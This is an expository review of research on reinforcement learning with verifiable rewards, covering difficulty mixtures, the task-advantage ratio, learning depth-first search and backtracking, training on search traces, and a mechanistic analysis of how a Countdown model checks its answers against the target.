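Ran-Milo and colleagues tested whether easy examples also matter in ordinary transformers by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small pretrained model, on systems of equations in which every variable is 0 or 1. A typical equation is x₃ = (x₄ + 1) mod 2. The prompt lists the equations for 15 variables in random order and asks for the value of one of them. A variable can depend on two others, so the dependencies form a branching network rather than a single chain. A problem's difficulty is the length of the longest path of dependencies leading to the requested variable. The researchers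 trained the model with GRPO for 800 steps, rewarding only the answer and its format, and tested it on 1,000 problems at the highest difficulty.

A similar experiment used arithmetic word problems and a 100-million-parameter model trained from scratch. The model had first learned to imitate worked solutions with up to ten operations, and the test problems needed 20. Its score is pass@128 on 197 problems.

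| Model | Trained on hardest problems only | Trained on a mixture | Mixture without the hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 52.9% | 96.2% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 50.2% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| From-scratch model (pass@128) | 43.15% | 84.77% | 78.68% |

The equations have only two possible answers, so accuracies of 52.9% and 50.2% are close to chance. After 800 steps of training on the same kind of problem they were tested on, the two pretrained models had learned almost nothing useful about it. Models given the same amount of training on a mixture of problems nearly solved the task, even when the mixture left out the hardest ones.

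The from-scratch results call for more caution, because a model that solves 43% of problems at least once in 128 tries may rarely solve any of them on the first try. The "easy" problems were also easy only relative to the rest of the mixture, which ranged from 10 to 20 operations. The easiest were at the upper limit of what the model had already practised.

Ran-Milo and colleagues provide good evidence that the easy problems in a mixture matter in themselves, not just for the variety they add. They compared mixtures with equal numbers of difficulty levels and equal shares of the hardest problems. For Qwen, levels 5, 10 and 15 gave 96.8%, while levels 13, 14 and 15 gave 52.9%. For the from-scratch model, levels 10, 13, 17 and 20 gave 80.2%, while levels 17 to 20 gave 48.2%.

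Contrary to the theory, training on very simple problems alone did not teach the language models to solve the hardest ones, although it worked perfectly for the one-layer transformer. In a larger model, a rule learned on short problems apparently does not extend automatically to long ones. A model with many layers can learn different methods for short and long problems, which the provable model cannot do with its three numbers.

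The evidence that the language model learned an efficient procedure is weaker than the evidence on training data. Ran-Milo and colleagues used a version of the equations with a single chain of dependencies. The efficient procedure is to trace the chain back from the target to a known value and then calculate forward. They sampled 100 correct solutions from the trained Qwen model, and the language model GPT-5.1 judged that 98 followed this procedure. The sample contains no failed attempts, and the figure does not show how Qwen solved such problems before training. Qwen may also have had few workable alternatives, since the researchers remark that calculating without first finding the chain seems far more difficult. In chain identification, by contrast, they proved that an inefficient policy would earn just as much reward.

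### When a correct step pays

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, look for a condition that applies beyond chain identification. They analyse a simplified stand-in for a language model rather than a transformer. At each step it picks one of a fixed set of skills, and each skill deterministically writes one token. Training uses only successful attempts, as in rejection fine-tuning, and changes only how often the model picks each skill.

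Whether training makes a choice more common depends on what they call the task-advantage ratio:

ρ = P(success if the model picks this skill here) / P(success if it picks another)

The average update is proportional to 1 − 1/ρ, and the other factors are never negative, so training reinforces the choice if ρ is above 1 and suppresses it if ρ is below 1. If picking a skill raises the chance of success from 20% to 30%, then ρ = 30/20 = 1.5 and the factor is 1/3. Training reinforces that choice whether or not the step is correct in any other sense.

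The ratio ρ helps explain the results on chains. In the illustration with a 50% rate of stray jumps, a forward first step on a 2-step walk raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%, so ρ is 1.5. On a 20-step walk, ρ is about 1.000002.

Barzilai and colleagues find the same weakness in parity problems. The input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a hidden subset of them. The model goes through the list and decides for each number whether to multiply it in or skip it. A single wrong decision makes the answer correct only half the time, and further mistakes don't lower that rate. A correct decision therefore helps only if all the others are correct too. For a model that starts by deciding at random, ρ is 1 + 1/2^(d−1), which for 20 numbers is again about 1.000002. The number of training steps needed grows exponentially with d.

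Learning is much faster if each mistake separately lowers the chance of success. Suppose that every wrong step multiplies this chance by λ, so that λ is the chance of recovering from it. The ratio of the chance of success after the right choice to that after a wrong one is then at least 1/λ, however long the solution is. With λ = 0.5, the right choice at least doubles the chance of success. Barzilai and colleagues prove that, if the right choice keeps a fixed advantage like this throughout training, the number of training steps grows roughly as the square of the solution's length. Training also takes longer if the base model rarely picks the right skills at the start. They argue that ordinary reasoning problems are closer to this case than to parity, because language models often reach a correct answer despite some faulty steps. This is plausible, but they do not measure the ratio in a real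 language model.

Their most troubling example needs only two steps. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and at each step the model writes 1 or 2. Writing 1 twice always earns the reward. Writing 2 twice earns it only when the prompt is 1, and mixed answers never do. Let p be the probability that the model writes 1 at each step. If it writes 1 first, it succeeds with probability p. If it writes 2 first, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Writing 1 therefore has the advantage only if

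p > (1 − p)/2, that is, p > 1/3

A model that starts above one third ends up with full reward. One that starts below it settles on writing 2 and earns the reward half the time, although it could have expressed the perfect solution from the start. More training makes this model worse because the reward, though frequent and informative, strengthens the inferior habit with each update.

### Learning at the edge of competence

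*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies how easy problems prepare a model for harder ones. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a program's check of the final answer. The paper describes training as most useful at the "edge of competence", on problems that the model has not yet solved but that are within its reach.

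In their task, the prompt contains a starting state and L operations, and the model has to apply the operations in order and name the final state. The model in their proof has one layer with softmax attention, followed by a feed-forward network that can carry out any single operation. The researchers freeze that network, so the model has to learn only which operation to attend to next. At the start, it attends to all of them equally.

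If Δ measures how far the probability of the correct next state exceeds that of an unrelated one, and there are d possible states, the reward is approximately

1/d + (1 − 1/d) Δ^L

This has the same form as the result for chains, a chance level plus a term that shrinks exponentially with length. Up to a critical length, an outcome reward teaches the model to attend to the right operation at each step. At more than about twice that length, the signal at the start is exponentially small. Training on the correct intermediate states avoids this problem because the model gets feedback on every step.

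Training on a mixture of lengths can also overcome it. The learning signal from problems of length L is proportional to Δ^L (1 − Δ), so it is weak both when the model almost always fails them and when it has nearly mastered them. If Δ is the same for all lengths, then at Δ = 0.7 the signal from problems of length 15 is about 35 times weaker than from those of length 5, and the signal from problems of length 35 is about 44,000 times weaker. At Δ = 0.9, the factors are about 3 and 24. This simplification favors the long problems, because their longer prompts spread attention more thinly. Practice on the short problems raises Δ until the longer ones start to contribute.

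Huang and colleagues prove that the gaps between problem lengths determine how smoothly the model progresses to longer problems. If each length is a moderate multiple of the one before, the model can start learning the next length while it still gets a training signal from the previous one. If the gaps are large, the model must master the shorter problems almost completely first, and its reward on the next length stays near zero for a long time before rising abruptly. The model learns the problems from easy to hard when trained on all of them together, so no one has to schedule them in that order.

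This does not contradict the theorem of Ran-Milo and colleagues, which leaves out examples of intermediate difficulty. In both analyses, training on easy examples eventually lets the model solve hard ones in polynomial time, even without intermediate examples. Huang and colleagues add that including them speeds up learning. In their setup the frozen network already performs each operation, so they show how a model learns to apply known steps in the right order, whereas Ran-Milo and colleagues show how training favours one successful procedure over another.

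Huang and colleagues' experiments broadly agree with their theory. Their one-layer model learned when trained only on problems of length 5, but stalled when trained only on length 15 or only on length 45. It made steady progress on a mixture of lengths 5, 15 and 45. On a mixture of 5 and 35, performance on the longer problems stayed near zero until the end of the run. This is consistent with a long plateau, but the jump predicted by the theory did not appear.

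They also trained small pretrained models with GRPO to multiply whole numbers. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps when trained on three- or four-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when trained only on five-digit numbers. Qwen3-4B-Base learned from four-, five- or six-digit numbers and generalized to numbers of up to nine digits. The five-digit failure probably has a simpler cause than the one in the theory. A model would almost never guess a ten-digit product correctly, so nearly every group would contain eight wrong answers and provide no training signal.

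In the mixed runs, the smaller model trained either on every length from three to nine digits or only on three, six and nine. When it trained on every length, progress on each length carried over to the next, and it began to solve even nine-digit problems. Its success rate on those problems stayed at zero with only the three lengths. The comparison is less clean for the larger model because its closely spaced mixture ended at 10 digits and its widely spaced one at 18, so the mixtures differed in their hardest problems as well as their spacing.

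Huang and colleagues vary difficulty only by changing the length of the problem. Harder problems in practice may also require rarer skills, which a model would not learn from shorter problems. They also do not analyze planning or search, where a model may have to abandon a step it has already taken.

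## How models learn to search and backtrack

A model has to search when several moves are possible and nothing shows in advance which one leads to the goal. It must try a branch, detect that the branch has failed, keep track of having tried it, and backtrack, which means returning to a point where other options remain. The simplest systematic method is depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end, returns to the last point with an untried option, and continues from there.

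### Two heads that carry out a depth-first search

Yang and colleagues prove that a small transformer can learn depth-first search from a reward for reaching the goal. In their proof, the model searches for the goal in a hidden tree with k children at each branching point, and the attempt ends if it repeats a move from the same node.

The model's input contains one record for each move so far. Each record has four entries: the node the model left, the move it made, the node it reached, and that node's label ("branching point" or "failed leaf"). Two attention heads read these records.

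The first head attends to records of the model leaving the current node. It retrieves the moves in those records, which are the branches already tried, and lowers their scores. The second head attends to records with the same label as the current node. It raises the score for going up if the label is "failed leaf" and lowers it if the label is "branching point".

Let s be the strength of the first head's suppression and q the strength of the second head's preference. If each head attends only to the records it is looking for, the scores at a branching point with m tried branches are

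tried branch: q/k − s/m

untried branch: q/k

up: −q

At a failed leaf, moving up scores q and each downward move scores −q/k. The suppression is divided by m because a head's attention weights sum to one and are split among the m tried moves.

One example is a three-way tree with q = 6 and s = 48. The root's first branch leads to a node A, whose three children are all failed leaves. The goal is at the end of the root's third branch. One possible search runs as follows.

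| Move | Position | Already tried here | Down 1 | Down 2 | Down 3 | Up | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Root | None | 2 | 2 | 2 | −6 | Down 1, to A |
| 2 | A | None | 2 | 2 | 2 | −6 | Down 2 |
| 3 | Failed leaf | None | −2 | −2 | −2 | 6 | Up |
| 4 | A | 2 | 2 | −46 | 2 | −6 | Down 1 |
| 5 | Failed leaf | None | −2 | −2 | −2 | 6 | Up |
| 6 | A | 1, 2 | −22 | −22 | 2 | −6 | Down 3 |
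| 7 | Failed leaf | None | −2 | −2 | −2 | 6 | Up |
| 8 | A | 1, 2, 3 | −14 | −14 | −14 | −6 | Up |
| 9 | Root | 1 | −46 | 2 | 2 | −6 | Down 3, to the goal |

A move that scores 8 points higher than another is about 3,000 times as probable, so the model almost always picks one of the highest-scoring moves. When several untried branches tie, it picks one of them at random.

At move 8, the critical one, all of A's children have failed, but A is still a branching point, so the second head continues to lower the score for going up. The model still goes up, with a probability of about 99.9%, because the first head has lowered the scores for all three downward moves even further. No component detects that the node is exhausted. Going up scores highest only if −q is greater than q/k − s/k, which means that s must be greater than (k + 1)q, or 24 in the example.

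Yang and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, this design finds the goal with probability at least 1 − ε in any such tree up to a chosen depth. If the environment has N possible nodes, a search takes at most 2N moves, because the model crosses each edge at most once in each direction. So if the chance of a wrong move is below ε/(2N) at every step, the total chance of failure is below ε.

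### Learning to give up on a branch

To study whether training finds such weights, Yang and colleagues start with all weights at zero, so the model moves at random, and reward it only for reaching the goal. They first train it on trees of depth 1, which have a root and k leaves. Early in this stage, the model learns to go down from the root and up from failed leaves, but it can't yet distinguish tried branches from untried ones. It later learns to avoid the tried ones.

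By the end of this stage, the model solves depth-1 trees almost perfectly, but its success rate on k-way trees of depth l is only on the order of 1/k^(l−1). In a depth-1 tree, the goal is always one of the root's children, so the model never encounters a branching point where every option has failed and doesn't learn to leave one. In a deeper tree, it can still try the leaves at the bottom, but it has to choose the right branch the first time at each of the l − 1 levels above. For a three-way tree of depth 4, the chance of that is 1/27, or about 4%.

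In the example, a model can master the shallow trees and still fail on the deeper ones. Suppose q is 6 but s has reached only 20. After the model has tried two branches, each of them scores −8 and the remaining branch scores 2, so it reliably picks the new one. After it has tried all three, each scores about −4.7 and going up scores −6, so it repeats a failed branch about 92% of the time, which ends the attempt.

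In the second stage, Yang and colleagues train the model on trees of depth 2, where it must abandon a wrong branch to reach the goal. They train only the weights that turn retrieved moves into suppression. After this training, the model finds the goal with probability at least 1 − ε in any full k-way tree up to the chosen maximum depth L, despite never having trained on a tree deeper than 2. It generalises because the same weights operate at every node, and the right move depends only on the node's label and the moves already made from it.

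Deeper trees require longer training. A longer search has more opportunities for error, so each move must be more reliable. The bound on the number of updates in the second stage grows as k^L, as does the number of leaves in a full-sized tree.

The proof applies when k is large, but Yang and colleagues' simulations used three-way trees. They trained the model for 1,000 updates on trees of depth 1 and 49,600 on trees of depth 2, with 256 attempts per update, and tested it on random trees of depths 1 to 4. They report that the weights converged to the predicted pattern and that the success rates broadly agreed with the theory.

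### Trying the likelier branches first

So far, every branch has been equally likely to contain the goal. Yang and colleagues prove that in this case, all policies that always find the goal need the same number of moves on average, whatever order they search in.

If some branches are more likely than others to lead to the goal, a good searcher should try those first. Discounting the reward encourages this. Reaching the goal on move h then earns γ^(h−1), where γ is slightly less than 1, so faster searches earn more. Without discounting, every policy that always finds the goal earns the full reward, however long it takes.

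In Yang and colleagues' simulation of this case, each branch was 0.9 times as likely as the one before it, so the probabilities were about 37%, 33% and 30%. In a tree of depth 1, finding the goal takes one move if the first choice is right, three if the second is and five if the third is. Trying the branches from most to least likely takes 2.86 moves on average, and the reverse order takes 3.14. The advantage is small, but they report that the model learned the best order with γ = 0.9 on trees of depth up to 3.

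They prove that this ranked search earns the highest discounted reward if γ is close enough to 1, and that the two-head transformer can carry it out, but not that training leads to it. They require γ to be close to 1 because a model that discounts too heavily might earn more by leaving an unlikely branch before exhausting it. For the simulation's settings, their proof works only for γ above about 0.985, so it doesn't cover the successful run with γ = 0.9.

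### How much the architecture decides in advance

This transformer's design may have left it little else to learn. Yang and colleagues set most blocks of the attention matrices to zero. The first head can compare only the current node with the nodes the model left earlier, and it can pass on only moves. The second head can compare and pass on only labels. The heads' separate roles were therefore set before training began. The environment also discourages repeated moves because they end the attempt at once, whereas a language model that retries a failed combination in Countdown loses only some time.

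Yang and colleagues can answer that the architecture determines what each head reads, but not how the model uses that information. If the weights had the opposite signs, the model would favour moves it had already made, or go up from every branching point. Their best evidence comes from the first training stage, in which a model with exactly this architecture learned to solve depth-1 trees almost perfectly but still failed on deeper ones. The architecture alone therefore does not guarantee depth-first search.

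This counters the claim that the outcome was inevitable. It doesn't show that an ordinary transformer would divide the work the same way, because the simulations use the same simplified model as the proofs. Ran-Milo and colleagues, by contrast, dropped most of their assumptions when they tested their theorems on chains.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary transformers have difficulty keeping track of what they have already searched. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained standard transformers to imitate the steps of search programs. In a depth-first search, the model has to detect when it has visited all k children of a node, but the record of those visits is scattered across the trace. On trees with a single root and k leaves, accuracy fell roughly as r^k, where r is the chance of retrieving one visit correctly. If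 r were 99%, the model would be right about 96% of the time with 4 children but only 53% of the time with 64. When they rewrote the traces so that each step listed the children already visited, the difficulty disappeared.

Phua and colleagues found another problem in harder tasks, such as colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour. Whether to backtrack should depend only on the current state of the search, but their models, with about six million parameters, sometimes made different decisions in the same state depending on how they had reached it. Hiding the earlier decisions from the models fixed this.

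These models learned by imitation, so the experiments don't contradict the theorem about rewards, but they suggest that the theorem's input format is favourable. Each record in that format stores a move together with the node where the model made it, so a single attention head can retrieve all the necessary information by matching one entry.

### Why correct solutions do not teach a model to turn back

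The usual alternative to training with a reward is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on correct solutions. In *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) prove that SFT on the shortest correct paths can leave a model almost unable to backtrack.

In Wei and Kim's graph, a starting point leads to a fork with W branches. Each branch contains K "diamonds" in a row and ends in a leaf, and one leaf is the target. A diamond is a pair of nodes joined by L parallel edges. The model is a table of probabilities for the next move given only the last one, not a transformer. Before the training that Wei and Kim compare, it picks at random among the available edges, including the one it just used.

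The shortest path to a leaf contains only forward moves. Imitation therefore teaches the model to keep going forward, but doesn't change what it does after a backward move. Suppose the model has reached the wrong leaf and started back. To pass a diamond, it must first cross it backward, which it does with probability L/(L + 1). It must then take the single edge that leads further back, rather than one of the L edges that lead forward across the diamond again, which it does with probability only 1/(L + 1). If it turns forward, it keeps going to the leaf, as it was trained to do, and has to start back again.

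With five parallel edges, the chance of getting back past one diamond without turning round is 5/6 × 1/6, or about 14%. The chance of getting past three in a row is about 1 in 373. Wei and Kim prove that the expected time to find the target grows exponentially with the length of the branches, as W × L^K.

Reinforcement learning removes the exponential growth in expected search time. The model's own attempts often enter wrong branches, so training also affects its backward moves. Wei and Kim prove that the model learns to keep moving in the same direction until it reaches a leaf or the fork. The expected time then grows only as W × K. In a simulation with 15 branches, 15 diamonds per branch and five parallel edges, it fell to about 900 moves, which matches the theory.

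Backtracking is harder to learn in the middle of a branch than at its ends. A model moving backward near a leaf has probably just found that the leaf was wrong, but one in the middle may have turned around by accident on the way out and should turn around again. Training can therefore make backward moves in the middle less likely at first. As forward moves become reliable, accidental turns become rare, and a backward move increasingly indicates that the branch has failed.

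One important limit of the theorem is that the model has no memory beyond its last move. When it returns to the fork, it chooses at random among all W branches, including the one it just left. It learns to return from a dead end but not to remember it. In Yang and colleagues' model, the first head does the remembering.

The other limitation is that the reward subtracts a penalty for every move, so it is not strictly an outcome reward. Each attempt continues until it reaches the target, so all attempts earn the same reward for success and the learning signal comes entirely from the penalty. Wei and Kim expect that limiting the number of moves would have the same effect, but they don't prove it.

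They also show that imitation can work if the training data contains examples of turning back. If a new model imitates the complete traces of the model trained by reinforcement learning, including its visits to wrong branches, its expected search time also grows only as W × K.

*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a language model solving Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. After training on correct solutions alone, the model backtracked 0.03 times per problem on average and solved 29% of the problems. After training designed to teach it to correct mistakes, it backtracked 4.5 times and solved 50%. But more backtracking is not always better. Before either kind of training, the model backtracked 114 times per problem and solved none.

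### Training on written-out searches

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced the practice of training language models on complete searches in Countdown. They wrote 12 simple search programs and recorded every state the programs explored, including dead ends, as text. They then trained a model with 250 million parameters to continue such text. The model is larger than most from-scratch models but was trained only on Countdown.

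One model learned from 500,000 searches, only 57% of which reached the target. A second model of the same size learned from 500,000 correct solutions with no failed attempts. On new puzzles with familiar targets, the first model solved 51% and the second solved 26%. The first model had to do all the arithmetic and keep track of the remaining numbers itself, and it made about two arithmetic errors per search.

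Gandhi and colleagues then rewarded the search model for success. Three rounds of rejection fine-tuning added about five percentage points to its accuracy. A reinforcement learning method with a critic added about six, using a reward for correctness and short traces. The improved models solved about 4% of a set of puzzles that none of the 12 programs could solve. They also explored different states than before, including more of the states favoured by programs that aimed for factors of the target.

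Models learn more easily from some kinds of trace than from others. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds on a task with a known best method. A model with 28.5 million parameters, trained from scratch, had to find the path with the lowest total weight through a graph with up to seven layers of nodes.

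The efficient method finds the lowest-weight route to every node in one layer before it moves on to the next. A depth-first method extends one route as far as it can and revises its results when it finds a lower-weight route to a node. Both methods always end with a lowest-weight path, but the efficient method took 33 steps on average, compared with 58 for the depth-first method.

The model that imitated the depth-first traces did better on new graphs, even when both models trained on the same number of tokens. In that comparison it saw about a third fewer graphs, because its traces were longer. Its lead was larger when both models trained on the same number of graphs.

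Length alone does not explain this. Traces that explored the graph in random order were also longer than the efficient ones, but they gave the worst results. Repeating every step of an efficient trace slightly reduced accuracy. When steps were repeated at random instead, the trained model tended to get stuck in loops. It found the path with the lowest total weight only 18% of the time when it always chose the most probable token, and 81% when it sampled tokens normally.

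Alberghi and colleagues suggest that depth-first traces are easier to predict because each step usually builds on the previous one. The model trained on them did assign higher probabilities to the tokens it wrote. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. The models also learned only by imitation, and training with a reward might favour a different kind of trace.

A model trained on search traces may also contain information that it can't easily use. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, a probe on a three-million-parameter Countdown model could detect whether the target was still reachable, but shifting the model's activations in the corresponding direction did not reliably improve its search.

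### Rewarding a model that already searches

Gandhi and colleagues judged each model by a single attempt, although searching takes far more computation than writing only the solution. Qin and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving both kinds of model the same computation. The backtracking model could write one search of up to 4,096 tokens, while the solution-only model could make many short attempts and succeeded if any was correct.

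Qin and colleagues trained models from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. The Countdown searches came from a depth-first program that abandoned a branch when the sum of the remaining numbers was too far from the target. This rule sometimes discarded the right branch, and the program solved only 57% of its 500,000 puzzles. The solution-only model learned from the 285,000 solutions the program found. For Sudoku, they combined depth-first search with seven techniques that human players use, and this program solved 98% of the puzzles.

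The solution-only model did better on Countdown at every level of computation, whereas the backtracking model did better on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the depth of the search. A four-number Countdown puzzle takes three operations, while their Sudoku puzzles had 50 to 60 empty cells to fill. They tested this explanation by chaining two Countdown puzzles, so that the model had to solve one before starting the other. This reduced the solution-only model's lead, and in some cases the backtracking model did better. Filling in ten more Sudoku cells at the start also narrowed the gap between the 38-million-parameter models, although the results for smaller models were unclear.

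The quality of the traces also matters. On Countdown, solution-only models improved with size between 3 and 144 million parameters, but backtracking models did not. The backtracking models were already close to the limits of the program they imitated. The Sudoku program solved almost every puzzle, so larger models could still improve by imitating it.

Repeated attempts help when a program can pick out a correct answer, as one can in both puzzles. When Qin and colleagues instead took the solution-only model's most frequent answer, this method did about as well as a single attempt. A model that has to judge its own attempts needs a way to check them.

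They then trained both Countdown models further with GRPO, using the same puzzles as before. The backtracking model had solved 51% of the 200 test puzzles when allowed its full 4,096 tokens. After GRPO, it solved nearly 70%. The program whose searches it had learned to imitate solved 57%, so the model can't have reached that level by copying the program more accurately.

Qin and colleagues conclude that the model discovered new search strategies. Their main evidence is a comparison of which puzzles the model and the program solve. They set a limit on the number of mistakes, where a mistake is a wrong final result reached before the right one. They then take the set of puzzles that the program solves within the limit and the set that the model solves within it, and calculate the Jaccard index:

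J = puzzles in both sets / puzzles in at least one set

Suppose the program solves 80 puzzles, the model solves 100, and 60 puzzles are solved by both. Together they solve 120 different puzzles, so J = 60/120 = 0.5. An index of 1 would mean that they solved exactly the same puzzles. The index was high before GRPO, as expected of an imitator, and lower afterward.

This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the index falls when the model becomes more accurate, even if it searches in much the same way. If the program solves 114 of the 200 test puzzles (57%), a model that solves the same 114 and 26 more has an index of 114/140, or 0.81. The index also compares only the puzzles solved, not the steps taken, so Gandhi and colleagues' method of comparing the states explored is more direct.

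Qin and colleagues provide some further support by plotting the number of mistakes on each puzzle. Before GRPO, the model tended to make many mistakes on the puzzles where the program made many. Afterwards, its counts often differed from the program's. Together with the higher success rate, this is good evidence that the model no longer follows the program's search closely, though it doesn't show what the model does instead.

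The change can be simple. Qin and colleagues also trained a model on depth-first traces that left out one intermediate step, so the model had to work it out without writing it down. This model solved 124 of the 200 puzzles without any reinforcement learning, compared with 102 for the model trained on full traces. Some of the possible improvement therefore comes from writing less for each branch.

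GRPO had a different effect on the solution-only model. Its success rate on the first attempt rose to about 40%, higher than any of the handwritten search strategies achieved with the same small amount of computation. But the original model could already solve all of these puzzles within 64 attempts. GRPO made the model more likely to find those solutions on the first attempt, but it also made its attempts more alike, so the trained model did worse than the original when both had many attempts per puzzle. The backtracking model improved at every level of computation, since it can try several alternatives within a single trace.

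## How a Countdown model checks its own answer

A model that searches also has to recognise when it has found the answer. In self-verification, a model checks its own steps and answers as it writes. Lee and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In context-based verification, the prompt contains something the answer has to match. In Countdown, for example, the model can compare each result with the target. In prior-based verification, the model has to rely on general knowledge from its training, for example to judge whether a line of a proof is valid.

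Their experiments cover only the first kind. They chose it because they could guess part of the mechanism in advance, namely that some attention heads should attend back to the target.

### A model with only one way of writing

Lee and colleagues trained their Countdown model on puzzles with three or four numbers. Their settings include a critic, which suggests they used PPO rather than GRPO. By the end of training, every trace was a list of attempts marked "(this works)" or "(not ...)".

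This loss of variety, which researchers call mode collapse and usually regard as a defect, let Lee and colleagues compare the model's internal vectors at the same point in thousands of attempts.

A mechanism found in a Countdown model may be specific to the one rigid form of check that the model uses. The model only has to compare two numbers, which is about the easiest check there is. A general reasoning model might check an answer by substituting it into the original equation, repeating the calculation another way, or expressing a doubt several paragraphs later.

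The probes read the model's vectors after it had finished an attempt, just before it wrote the opening bracket that precedes the verdict. After the first few layers, their accuracy was mostly above 90%. Lee and colleagues also added the direction the probes found to the vectors in layers 24 to 36, which sometimes made the model declare success when it had failed. For example, given the numbers 3, 87 and 38 and the target 46, it reached 52 and wrote "Yes, we got it!" They present only three such examples, and in one of them the model soon retracts this and writes "No luck", so the examples illustrate the effect but don't measure how often it occurs.

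### Vectors that promote "success" and "failed"

To find out what turns this information into a verdict, Lee and colleagues examined the feed-forward networks. In Qwen2.5-3B, each of these networks has 11,008 neurons, and each neuron has a fixed output vector. The network multiplies every output vector by its neuron's activation and adds up the results. The activation is

SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the incoming vector, g and u are the neuron's two sets of input weights, and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

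In every layer, they picked the 50 output vectors most similar to the probe's direction for a right answer ("valid" vectors) and the 50 most similar to its direction for a wrong one ("invalid" vectors). These 3,600 vectors are 0.9% of the model's 396,288 output vectors. They converted the vectors into tokens to see which words each makes more probable. One valid vector in layer 30 promotes "correctly" and the Chinese words for "correct" and "appropriate", while an invalid vector in layer 26 promotes the Chinese for "failed" and "not enough". Most of the vectors with a recognisable meaning are in the second half of the model.

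The logit lens shows the same words emerging. After a correct attempt, the most probable token at layer 29 is "SUCCESS", with an average probability of 0.44, and by the last layer it is "this", with 0.98. After a wrong attempt, Chinese phrases such as "does not conform" have high probability in the late layers before "not" becomes the most probable token. Lee and colleagues point out, but do not explain, that the success words tend to be English and the failure words Chinese.

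These vectors contribute to the verdict but do not determine it alone. Switching off the valid vectors lowers the probability of "this" after a correct attempt from 0.98, though the paper reports the new value inconsistently, as 0.54 in one passage, 0.70 in another, and 0.51 in an appendix. At all three values, "this" remains more probable than "not".

Also switching off the invalid vectors makes the model fail more often to confirm a right answer. This is surprising, because those neurons should be inactive when the answer is right. It happens because SiLU doesn't turn an inactive neuron off completely. SiLU(−1), for example, is about −0.27. If u · x is 2, the activation is −0.54, and the network adds a small multiple of the reversed output vector. For many invalid vectors, the reverse direction also has a meaning. One vector in layer 27 promotes words such as "inefficient", and its reverse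 promotes "successfully". An inactive invalid neuron can therefore give a slight push towards success, and ablation removes that push. The effect would not occur with ReLU, which sets negative inputs to exactly zero. The direction of the push also depends on the sign of u · x, so not every inactive invalid neuron will push towards success.

### Three heads that look back at the target

Lee and colleagues next looked for attention heads that give at least 10% of their attention to the target when the model has just written a correct result. They found 33 among the model's 576 heads (an earlier version of the paper counted 25). These heads attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token, so if the model has just written 28, they attend to the 28 in the prompt. Lee and colleagues call them "previous-token heads", which is confusing because that name usually refers to heads that attend to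 the position immediately before the current one.

Most of these heads are in the first half of the model, before most of the valid vectors, so they could plausibly be what activates them. To find the heads best suited to doing so, Lee and colleagues scored each one from the weights alone, without running the model:

score = average of SiLU(gW) · (uW) over the chosen valid neurons

W is the matrix that the head applies to the information it copies, and g and u are again a neuron's input weights. A high score means that the head's output tends to activate the valid neurons. The score leaves out the effects of the layers between the head and the neuron and any interaction between heads, so it is only useful for finding candidate heads, which then have to be tested by ablation.

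Researchers switched off attention heads one after another, in order of score, until the model stopped confirming correct answers. Switching off three heads in layer 17 (heads 10, 11 and 14) was enough.

The test used 300 problems that the intact model had solved and correctly marked as solved. Lee and colleagues let the model write 100 tokens and switched off the chosen components only when it was about to give a verdict, so that the rest of the search was unaffected. Removing all the target-attending heads disabled confirmation almost completely, and so did removing only the three heads. The model reached the right result, marked it as wrong and went on searching. Sometimes it contradicted itself, as when it wrote "68 - 11 + 5 = 62 (not 62)" for the target 62 and then gave that expression as its answer. Lee and colleagues count these cases as partial successes of the ablation and suggest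 that some other part of the model still detected the match.

Removing the three heads reduced the activations of most of the top valid neurons to near zero or below. This supports the proposed mechanism, in which the heads find the target, their output activates the valid neurons, and those neurons make the success words more probable. The heads must also act through other routes, because removing them reverses the model's verdict and removing the valid vectors does not.

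All 300 test cases were correct attempts, so an ablation that made the model write "not" after every attempt would get a perfect score. The result therefore does not show that the model needs the same heads to reject a wrong answer. It fits the idea that the model writes "not" by default, as one would expect when most attempts fail, and that the heads supply the evidence needed to override this default.

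The number of heads, three, also depends on the method. The score used the top 200 valid neurons. With 50 neurons, Lee and colleagues had to remove 15 heads to get the same effect, and with 300 they had to remove 12. Ranking the heads by how much they attend to the target meant removing eight, and two other rankings meant removing 17 each. Head 14 of layer 17 appears in all seven sets they list, and heads 10 and 11 appear in six each. These heads therefore seem to matter more than the others, but the count of three comes from the most favourable of several rankings. Lee and colleagues claim only to have found necessary components of a possibly larger circuit.

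The probe results also show that the three heads can't be the only place where the model compares its result with the target, since probes could decode the verdict with over 90% accuracy long before layer 17.

### What a comparison with the target cannot catch

One trace printed in the paper shows the limits of this kind of check. Given the numbers 3, 87 and 38 and the target 46, the unmodified model first tries 87 − 38 − 3, which is the solution, since 87 − 38 = 49 and 49 − 3 = 46. But the model calculates it as 116 − 3 = 113, marks it "(not 46)" and moves on. The check correctly rejects 113, but it doesn't cover the arithmetic that produced that number.

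Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found a similar weakness in four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, none of them trained on Countdown. The models read short word problems, each with a worked solution, and judged whether the solution was valid. In one type of faulty solution, the calculation and the final answer disagree, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." In another, the final answer repeats the calculation's error, so Jane has 16 apples.

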